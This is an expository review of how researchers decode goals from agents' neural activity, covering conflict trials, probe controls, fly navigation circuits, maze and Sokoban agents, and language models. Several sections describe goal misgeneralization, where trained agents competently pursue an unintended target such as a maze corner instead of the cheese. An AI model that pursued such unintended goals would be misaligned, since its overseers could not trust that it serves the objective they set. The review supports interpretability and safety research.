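Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trips in an arena with five equally common goal locations. It heads for the true goal on 900 trips and for one of the other four locations on the remaining 100. Suppose also that its network encodes the true goal on every trip, so those 100 trips are conflict trials.

A researcher now fits a "goal decoder" that detects only the agent's chosen destination. It identifies the right goal on all 900 successful trips, so it scores 90%, which looks excellent compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On the conflict trials it scores 0%, because the chosen destination is never the goal.

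A decoder that detects the goal, but noisily, might be right 85% of the time on both kinds of trip. Its overall score is below the 90% baseline in this example, yet it is much better evidence that the network encodes the goal. Only the conflict trials show whether a decoder detects the goal or the choice. Well-trained agents produce few such trials, so a maze-solving network that sometimes heads somewhere other than the goal is very useful.

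The researcher also needs conflict trials to fit the decoder. On successful trips the goal and the chosen destination have the same label, so the decoder may rely on whichever signal is easier to read. It could then fail on conflict trials even though the network encodes the goal. A better design is to fit one decoder to the goal and another to the chosen destination on some of the conflict trials, then test both on the rest.

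This design needs at least three destinations. With only two, an agent that heads for the wrong place reveals the right one by elimination, so a decoder that detects the choice could identify the goal every time. With five, elimination raises the chance level from 20% to 25%, but the choice can reveal more if the agent's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if the agent tends to stop one place short of its goal, its choice almost identifies the goal.

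### The same test in language models

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each puzzle had several candidate answers, and the models often mentioned wrong candidates before the right one. They examined the network's activity just before a model named a wrong candidate, using only cases where the model had not yet mentioned its eventual answer. They trained one decoder to predict the name the model was about to write and another to predict its final answer.

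In Qwen3.5-4B, the decoder for the next name was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the decoder for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Results were similar in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Han and colleagues aligned the texts at the point where the final answer first appeared in the conclusion. The answer decoder scored 18.2% sixteen tokens (words or parts of words) before that point and 85.7% one token before it. A researcher who tested the decoder only one token before the answer might have concluded that the model had reached a decision, when the decoder could simply have been detecting the next word.

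Han and colleagues also tested whether the decoder was too weak to find the answer earlier on. They planted an artificial answer signal in the activity, and the decoder found it even at a tenth of full strength. The model could still have encoded its answer in some other form. The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge exam questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next mention. The model, task and decoder all differed from the earlier tests, so the researchers could not identify what caused the reversal.

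In navigation, the next name corresponds to the next place on the route, and the final answer corresponds to the destination. A supposed goal decoder may instead be tracking the doorway the agent is about to go through.

### Four combinations

Whether a network encodes the goal and whether the agent goes there are separate questions, so there are four possible results:

| Can researchers decode the goal? | Does the agent go there? | What this supports | What else could explain it |
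|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent may steer by its goal signal | A habit leads to the same place, or the decoder is reading the choice |
| Yes | No | The agent has the information, but its route depends on something else | It has misjudged its own position, computed the route badly or headed for a competing target |
| No | Yes | The agent may be following a cue or a habit | The network encodes the goal in a form that the decoder cannot read |
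| No | No | Missing knowledge may explain the failure | The decoder missed the goal signal, or the agent would have gone elsewhere anyway |

The most informative trips are those where the goal can be decoded but the agent goes somewhere else, provided the decoder works on such trips. A high decoding score on successful trips does not show that it does.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measured reward and decoded knowledge separately in recurrent agents. Each agent sees a string of symbols that move a hidden machine between states, and it chooses about half of the symbols itself. It earns a reward if the machine finishes in an acceptable state. In one task, the machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent has to finish on an even count.

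Allchin uses the term "perception gap" for cases where a network could represent the machine's state but the trained agent's network does not, and "planning gap" for cases where the state is decodable but reward stays low. Low reward alone does not show which gap an agent has. To find out what the networks could represent, Allchin trained the same type of network with the correct states as labels, and it learned to identify them perfectly.

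Allchin's test on new machines included 103 in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. For 86 of these, agents trained by reward did not encode the machine's state well enough to pass the decoding test. Most of the agents that failed earned low reward, but a few earned high reward. The test decodes the agent's situation, not its goal, so a planning gap does not necessarily mean that the agent is pursuing a different goal.

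### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers cannot avoid these problems by studying only the agent's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can infer from an agent's choices, even if the agent always takes the action it expects to work best.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose effects are related to blood pressure. They construct two internal models that predict the same results in training, then suppose that another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under this change, one model predicts that A will work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. Two systems with these models would behave identically in training but choose opposite treatments once the drug is introduced.

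Bellot and colleagues also calculate how far the training data narrow down the system's expectations. A's advantage over B would be 1 if the system expected A to work for every patient and B for none, and −1 in the reverse case. From the data, an observer can conclude only that the system puts A's advantage between −0.4 and 0.8, and so cannot rule out either choice.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. If the system has learned a proxy that is present in at least 90% of cases where the intended outcome occurs, the limits loosen to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended outcome, both limits fall to −1 and the data don't help. Similarly, if the goal in every training maze is at the end of the longest corridor, an agent looking for the goal and one looking for the end of that corridor will take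 the same paths.

Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may be unable to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how much of its ability an agent uses:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average reward, R₀ is the reward from random actions, and R_c is the reward the agent would earn by fully using its abilities. The researchers estimate R_c by testing the necessary skills one at a time. If a navigation agent reached its goal 30 times, an agent moving at random reached it 10 times, and an agent fully using the same skills reached it 50 times, the score would be 0.5.

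Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models available in early 2025, which had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The models took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when their only task was to estimate a block's height, and most scored below 1. A low score shows that a model didn't use its full ability, but not why. The researchers note that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal stated in the prompt, and that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping their outputs short.

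Arghal and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in their grid-navigating language model when they added a useless key. The model picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. These moves could come from a learned attraction to keys or from a mistaken belief that it needed this key.

### Checking the decoder

One way to check that a decoder's score reflects what the network has learned is to fit the same decoder to an untrained network, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their blind agents. This shows how much the decoder can get from the network's inputs and design alone. However, the comparison does not separate the goal from the choice, because if researchers move an untrained network along a trained agent's path, the path points towards wherever the agent was going.

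In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much decoders rely on memorising. Their decoders identified words as nouns, verbs and so on from a language model's activity. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a decoder could learn only by memorising.

| Decoder | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
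|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two decoders were equally accurate on the real labels, but the linear decoder's accuracy is better evidence about the language model because that decoder was less able to memorise.

Control tasks remain a standard check and are included in Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey, but the method has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the decoder alone explains success on random labels, since a network that represents every word distinctly makes the labels easier to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit both the decoder and the labels. A decoder that has to memorise its answers takes more bits to describe.

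In a navigation study, the equivalent of memorising words is recognising a maze and recalling where its goal was. Testing the decoder on mazes it was not fitted on prevents this. At a minimum, no episode should supply both fitting and test data, a rule Allchin followed. Goals stay fixed for many steps at a time, so a fair set of random labels should too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this by swapping whole sequences of labels between trials.

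None of these checks would detect a decoder that reads the agent's choice of destination instead of its goal. Shuffling the goal labels breaks their link with both, so the decoder would fail on the shuffled labels and appear highly selective. Navigation researchers could detect it by shuffling goal labels only among trips on which the agent headed for the same place, because the decoder would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control, shuffling labels only among examples from the same position in a chain of reasoning so that position alone cannot explain a decoder's advantage.

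They could also measure what the network adds to the information already in the agent's behaviour. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do this by fitting two decoders and subtracting one score from the other:

gain = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

One decoder receives baseline information B and the network's activity h, while the other receives B with zeros in place of h. In a navigation study, B could contain the chosen destination, the next action and the value estimate.

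In the example of 1,000 trips, B alone gives a score of 90%. Suppose adding the network's activity raises this to 94%, with no new mistakes on the successful trips. The activity has then let the decoder identify the goal on 40 of the 100 conflict trials. A decoder that received only the activity might score 85%, below the 90% baseline, even though the activity contains information that B lacks.

Statistical adjustment cannot replace conflict trials. Its result depends on what the researchers include in B. If they leave out the agent's later path, a plan to turn left in ten steps could be mistaken for knowledge of the goal. And if the agent always reaches its goal, B already gives a perfect score, so the network's activity cannot improve it.

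### Information that the agent may not use

Even a goal signal that passes all these checks may have no effect on where the agent goes. Arghal and colleagues tried to change their language model's moves by replacing some of its activity with activity recorded when the agent or the goal was on a different square. Their decoders could read the map from a single layer at certain points in the text, but replacing one layer's activity at those points did not change the moves. Replacing the activity in every layer did change them, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move.

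Timing may explain part of this. As the model reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the decoded map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the decoded next move. By the time researchers edit a goal signal, the network may already have used it to select a move.

*Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction from a network's activity (one weighted combination of its units) does not test whether the network needs the information that direction carries. Other combinations may carry the same information, and a newly fitted decoder could find it there.

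Other experiments do show that agents use what is in their memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), researchers started recurrent navigation agents with a memory state recorded after their behaviour had settled. This cut the typical time to settle from about 250 steps to 50. The benefit disappeared when the researchers randomised the parts of the state most correlated with the task, but not when they randomised the rest. The agents evidently used those parts, which might store the goal's location, a commitment to a route, or both.

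### Two interventions

To separate knowing from choosing, researchers would have to change each without changing the other. Suppose an agent remembers a red box in the north-east corner of a room and a blue box in the south-west, and normally heads for the red one. One intervention would change the red box's remembered location to the north-west without affecting the agent's preference for red. The other would make the agent prefer blue without affecting either remembered location.

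| Intervention | Agent heads | Decoded location of red box |
|---|---|---|
| None | North-east | North-east |
| Move the remembered red box | North-west | North-west |
| Make the agent prefer blue | South-west | North-east |

If both predictions held, the network would have separate signals for where the red box is and whether to go there. If every edit that changed the agent's preference also changed the box's decoded location, the network would probably use one signal for both. The grid-cell agent allowed only the first intervention, because it stored a single goal.

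An edit that sends the agent north-west may have moved its goal as intended, or may only have made it veer left. Researchers could distinguish these by starting the agent from several places. Its paths should converge on one spot if the goal moved, but would all bend the same way if the edit only biased its steering. After making the agent prefer blue, they could also test whether it still remembered the red box by restoring its original preference and starting it somewhere unfamiliar. If it then went to the red box without searching, that memory must have survived in a usable form.

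The edit should also leave unrelated information intact. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for edits to networks that predict how a scene will unfold. A single edit has to produce the whole intended sequence of events, not just change a decoder's output, and researchers have to compare it with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

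### How a fly turns towards its goal

Neuroscientists have run some of these tests on fruit flies. A fly held in place walks on a floating ball, facing a screen that shows a bright bar. When the fly tries to turn, the bar shifts much as the sun would. Flies in this setup often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a constant, seemingly arbitrary angle to the bar.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, recorded two groups of neurons in flies, EPG and FC2. Each group has a bump of activity whose position among the cells indicates a direction. The correlation between the bump's position and that of a bar displayed to the fly was 0.88 for EPG and 0.61 for FC2. While a fly is walking steadily, its heading and its goal direction are the same, so either group could represent either direction.

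The researchers separated the two by making the bar jump 90 degrees, which looked to the fly like a sudden turn. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, as a heading signal should. On average, the FC2 bump stayed where it was, and the flies turned back to their previous direction.

A third group, the PFL3 cells, compares heading with goal direction. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

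f(cos(H − Hₚ) + d cos(G − Gₚ))

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, Hₚ and Gₚ are the directions the cell prefers, and d is the relative strength of the goal input. The function f is nonlinear. The cells form a left group and a right group, with heading preferences shifted in opposite directions. In the model of Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, each shift is 67.5 degrees.

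A simplified version shows how this produces a turn. Let f square its input, let d equal 1, and let e be the angle by which the fly is facing to the right of its goal. When the activity of each group is added up, most terms are the same on both sides. The difference between the right and left groups is proportional to

cos(e + 67.5°) − cos(e − 67.5°) = −1.85 sin e

The circuit converts two allocentric directions, the fly's heading and its goal direction, into an egocentric command. If the fly faces 30 degrees to the left of its goal, e is −30 degrees and the difference is 0.92. The right group is more active, so the fly turns right. When the fly faces its goal, the difference is zero.

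The difference is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so it could get stuck there. Westeinde and colleagues found that a related group of cells, PFL2, is most active then and makes the fly turn faster.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also used light to activate FC2 cells at two sites, which should represent directions about 180 degrees apart. The flies adopted headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. Activating PFL3 cells on one side of the brain made flies turn towards that side. Activating PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, did not have this effect. The researchers could therefore change a fly's goal direction through one group of cells and its steering through another.

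Changing the goal direction resembles moving the remembered red box. The closest result to a change of preference comes from Westeinde and colleagues, whose flies corrected their course after only some jumps of the bar. In their model, a single number scales the inputs to the PFL2 and PFL3 cells. Lowering it weakens steering towards the goal without changing the goal direction, and the researchers suggest that the brain may adjust a fly's commitment to its goal in this way. They inferred this from natural variation, without manipulating the scaling directly. The comparison is also limited because a less committed fly just wanders more, whereas the agent in the example switches to another box.

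Both teams had to infer a fly's goal from its behaviour. To compare EPG and FC2 cells, Mussells Pires and colleagues used only jumps after which the fly clearly returned to its earlier heading. A fly that did not return might have abandoned its goal or kept it without acting on it.

It is also uncertain whether the FC2 cells store the goal. The researchers sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and they suggest that the memory of the goal might lie in the connections to these cells. In that case, FC2 activity would represent the direction the fly is pursuing, and the fly might store other directions elsewhere in its brain. Testing this would require a fly that had learned two directions and was following only one.

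## Agents that encode a goal and go somewhere else

Agents that perform well rarely produce conflict trials, but researchers can create such trials by moving something that stayed in one place throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a simulated mouse that learned to reach cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and navigated to the corner.

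Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. An agent whose skills had failed would get stuck or wander. To tell the two apart, the researchers compare two explanations of a path:

P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

Here p_agent is the path's average probability under policies that each aim for some square, and p_device is its average probability under arbitrary rules of movement. Among sample paths in a small grid, one that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, although it missed the actual goal. A path that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. This measure uses only behaviour, so it cannot show whether an agent heading for the old position had registered the new one.

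### The whole maze in view, and no memory

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each with the cheese placed within a top-right region of a different size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the internals of the network trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

The network has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors across an image, and each detector produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. At every step the network receives a picture of the entire maze, including the agent and the cheese, and outputs a move in one of four directions or an instruction to stay put. It has no recurrent layer, so nothing carries over from one step to the next.

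The picture shows where both the agent and the cheese are. This rules out two common explanations for a missed goal, that the agent forgot where the cheese was or that it lost track of its own position through accumulated errors.

Because the network has no memory, experiments on it also cannot show whether an agent can remember one goal while pursuing another. Its signal for the cheese is closer to perception than to memory, whereas the grid-cell agent had to return to an unmarked place from memory. The network cannot keep a destination from one square to the next, since identical pictures always produce identical action probabilities.

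### What predicts the choice

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these, the cheese lay outside the 5-by-5 corner, and the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a point the researchers call the decision square. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each place.

The agent reached the cheese, as its designers wanted, in 71.4% of these mazes and missed it in about 1,500. In some of the mazes where it missed the cheese, it did not reach the corner either.

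The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Larger distances made the agent less likely to reach the cheese. Predictions from all three were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

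Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues are particularly interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square, because an ideal agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps. They interpret its influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. The evidence is fairly weak, because when they repeated the analysis on 13 networks, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect in the opposite direction in another.

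Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. One could equally describe it as having a single preference that weighs cheese against the corner and discounts distant cheese. Both descriptions fit the figures and the training. The cheese was always near the corner during training, so an agent could do well by heading for the corner and turning towards the cheese once it was close, and was never rewarded for crossing the maze to reach cheese somewhere else.

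### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activity at the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, the active spot moved with it. They didn't need a decoder, because positions in the grid correspond to positions in the picture.

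To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activity with their activity from a second maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the agent act as if the cheese were in the second maze's location when the two differ.

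Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activity with activity from a donor maze changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice, and much of that effect depends on where the cheese is.

The first figure may be well below 100% because the new location lies in the same direction as the old one, the agent ignores the cheese in both places, or other parts of the network still carry the true location. The 11% suggests that the channels hold some information besides the cheese's location, such as details of the walls.

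A second measurement suggests that the 11 cheese-tracking channels may also hold other information. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the donor's cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed, but most of that effect remained when the location was the same. The researchers acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. The average includes many squares where the agent has only one sensible move, so it probably understates the effect at the decision square.

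### Redirecting the agent with one number

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. In one of the 11, they set a single number at a chosen position to a large positive value and left the other 32,767 numbers in the layer unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This resembles the experiment in which Banino and colleagues replaced the grid-cell agent's goal code, but here the researchers had to find the signal first.

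The edit did not work everywhere. Targets far from the path between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach, just as the agent was more likely to ignore real cheese when it was far from the corner. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to each target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

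The score does not automatically fall as the path gets longer, so near and far targets can be compared. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These averages apply to each step. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. The score does not count cases where the agent arrives after a detour or a pause.

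Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels must be only part of the network's signal for the goal.

### Does the network still encode cheese that it ignores?

The mazes where the agent ignored the cheese count as conflict trials only if the network still encoded the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues do not report comparing the channels' activity in these mazes and in mazes where the agent reached the cheese.

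Their donor experiments come closest to showing an agent that encodes a goal and goes somewhere else. When the donor maze had its cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually still headed for the top right, even though the 11 channels contained a pattern for distant cheese. But the real cheese was still in the input image, where the rest of the network could detect it. The agent may have ignored the planted location because it conflicted with the real one.

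The network's design also makes it likely that the encoding survives, because a convolutional layer applies the same detectors across the whole picture. A channel that marks cheese near the corner should therefore mark it elsewhere too. The agent's behaviour within a single maze also supports this. Because the network has no memory, Mini and colleagues could place the agent on every square in turn and calculate what it would do there. In one example, it headed for the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from squares further away. The cheese was in the same place throughout, so the network could detect it in that maze and find a route to it, at least from close by.

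A direct test would use the roughly 1,500 mazes in which the agent missed the cheese. Researchers could compare the 11 channels' activity at the cheese's location in these mazes with that in successful mazes where the cheese was equally far away, then repeat the comparison in later layers. A signal that stayed strong halfway through the network but faded near the output would suggest that the network encodes the cheese's location and then discards that information while choosing a move.

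### Hiding the cheese or strengthening the corner

Editing a cheese-tracking channel changes the goal location that the network encodes, but not how strongly the agent prefers the goal. Mini and colleagues also tried two broader edits that might seem to change the agent's preferences.

Researchers recorded one layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent navigated made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. The evidence favours the simpler explanation that the agent no longer registered the cheese, over the possibility that it registered the cheese but no longer pursued it. In most of the examples, the agent behaved as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position,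 whereas a general loss of interest in cheese would not depend on where the cheese was.

The other edit comes closer to changing a preference. The researchers altered a maze so that its open squares extended further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activity in the original maze from its activity in the altered one. Adding this difference to the network's activity made the agent more likely to head for the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network encodes the corner's priority and that the edit raises it. The edit could also have made the network represent an open path that was not there, which would change its representation of the maze rather than a preference.

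Neither edit worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. A single adjustable preference should shift in both directions unless it is already near its limit. To show that the corner edit changed only the preference, the researchers would also need to check that later layers still encoded the cheese's location, but they do not report such a check.

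### Why the agent learned to go to the corner

The network may have no signal for the corner like the one it has for the cheese. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so the network needs activity that changes with the cheese's position. The corner was a good destination in every training maze, so the tendency to go there could be built into the weights. A decoder might then miss it, because a decoder can only find something that varies between its examples.

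It may be difficult to find such a tendency by examining the weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given a network's weights could not identify which task the network had learned. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because many different networks can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about activity in a single network, which Mini and colleagues studied. But it does show that finding a signal for the cheese is different from finding what makes the agent prefer one destination to another.

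*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this problem as "goal-environment ambiguity". An agent that performs well across many situations must have learned much about how its environment works, but if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns.

Even a small difference in reward may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the cheese rather than the corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze task and varied the proportion of training mazes with cheese away from the corner. If that proportion is 1%, an agent that always goes to the corner can still collect about 99% of the available reward. With ordinary training, agents kept favouring the corner until about 10% of the mazes had cheese elsewhere.

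The researchers then tried training that concentrates on the agent's failures. They measured the agent's regret in each maze:

regret = best possible average reward − the agent's average reward

A corner-seeking agent has high regret only in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. When training repeatedly returned to high-regret mazes, agents learned to go to the cheese even if only 1% of the original mazes had it away from the corner. The proportion needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues studied a platform game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. They found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it.

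In the same platform game, an agent's value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time. A researcher who had decoded the agent's goal from its value estimate would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

An agent that faces two possible targets does not necessarily behave erratically. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then gave them mazes containing two objects. They assigned each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

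P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A))

For about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents that learned to reach one object and were later trained to reach another kept some preference for the first object's features. An agent that goes past its current goal may therefore be following a preference from earlier in its training.

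Neither of these follow-ups looked for goal signals inside the agents, and both used networks without memory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard design with an ordinary layer, as Langosco and colleagues had done. Allchin studied recurrent agents and treats high reward without knowledge of the hidden state as a form of goal misgeneralization. However, Allchin did not test whether the agents remembered one goal while pursuing another. Such a test would need an agent that sees the cheese once, loses sight of it, and heads for the corner. Researchers could then try to decode the cheese's location from the agent's memory as it moves there.

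### A recurrent agent that stores its route

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows how a recurrent agent can represent its choice internally in the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the complete 8-by-8 board at every step. Each of its three recurrent layers keeps a grid of memory that lines up with the board, with 32 numbers per square.

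The researchers trained decoders to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Other decoders predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off the square. Each decoder received only the 32 numbers for that square. They did far better than decoders that received the contents of the same square on the board. The board shows walls, boxes and targets, but not which route the agent will take, so the memory must also have contained information about the chosen route.

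The route decoded from the agent's memory also changed when the researchers held the agent in place for five steps at the start of a puzzle, and it came to match the agent's later moves more closely. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box to one target and then switched to another. Both targets were visible throughout, so no new target had prompted the switch.

The researchers made the agent carry out a worse plan by editing this signal in puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the decoder's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

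| Layer edited | Agent's route: decoder's pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: decoder's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The board did not change, and the agent still finished the puzzle. This looks like a change in the agent's choice but not its knowledge. However, the "never" pattern is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent will not go there or that it represents the way as blocked.

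Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show why this ambiguity matters in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined a separately trained network of the same type and labelled the 96 channels of its memory by hand. Eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and 59 store planned movements. When they erased what the 59 movement channels had stored from earlier steps, the proportion of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen movement channels.

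The network builds a route by extending it forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When two routes are equally good, both appear in the movement channels at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active, so the network had represented an alternative that it would normally have rejected.

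Obstacles also produce negative values in the movement channels, and these values spread back along a route and erase it. A low value on a square can therefore come from a wall or from competition with a better route. Researchers could find out which of these an edit imitates by checking whether the agent still pushes a different box across the square it supposedly avoids. If it does, the edit has changed the plan for one box without making the square seem impassable.

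Taufeeque and colleagues also found that decoders used some channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a decoder. The gap was smaller for box movements (86.3% versus 82.5%).

In these experiments, the agents use their memory to work out a route, not to remember an unseen goal. The experiments show that a recurrent network can store its chosen route separately from the positions of surrounding objects, but they include no trial in which the agent pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

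### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid and gave it its goal in words. At every step, the model read a text version of the whole grid, reasoned in writing and then chose a move.

The researchers trained decoders to label each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor from the model's activity just before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, a decoder with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear one labelled 39.1% correctly. The better decoder located the agent and the goal only roughly. It tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

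They then treated this decoded map as the model's beliefs. They took the most likely squares for the agent and the goal, calculated the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the model's actual moves. If the real goal was to the model's right but the decoded goal was to its left, a move to the left counted as wrong in the real grid and right according to the model's beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right according to these beliefs.

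Part of that figure could be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to a goal that lies diagonally from it, so about half of its moves would be correct according to a map unrelated to the model's beliefs. In a maze without loops, only one move is right, so the share would be about a quarter. The measured share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes, so beliefs explain the errors in open grids much better than those in mazes.

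The decoded map also didn't fully match what the model acted on. About 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in reality, depending on the size of the grid, so the decoding was probably wrong in those cases. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each position. More moves fit when they allowed up to ten, but allowing more positions also gives a move more chances to count as right.

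The useless key may create a conflict between goals. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. Without the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones were towards the key, which suggests that the key strongly influenced the model's mistakes but had little effect on its overall behaviour.

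In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to the key might take each path half the time, but the model could also have favoured that path for some other reason. The researchers ran matching grids without the key and found that the routes differed considerably, though they do not report how often the model took the same path in those grids.

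Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. To distinguish this from a simple misunderstanding, they would need to know what the model represented as it moved towards the key. Their map decoder had no label for keys, and they used it only on grids without keys, so they cannot say whether the model still encoded the goal's position while moving towards one.

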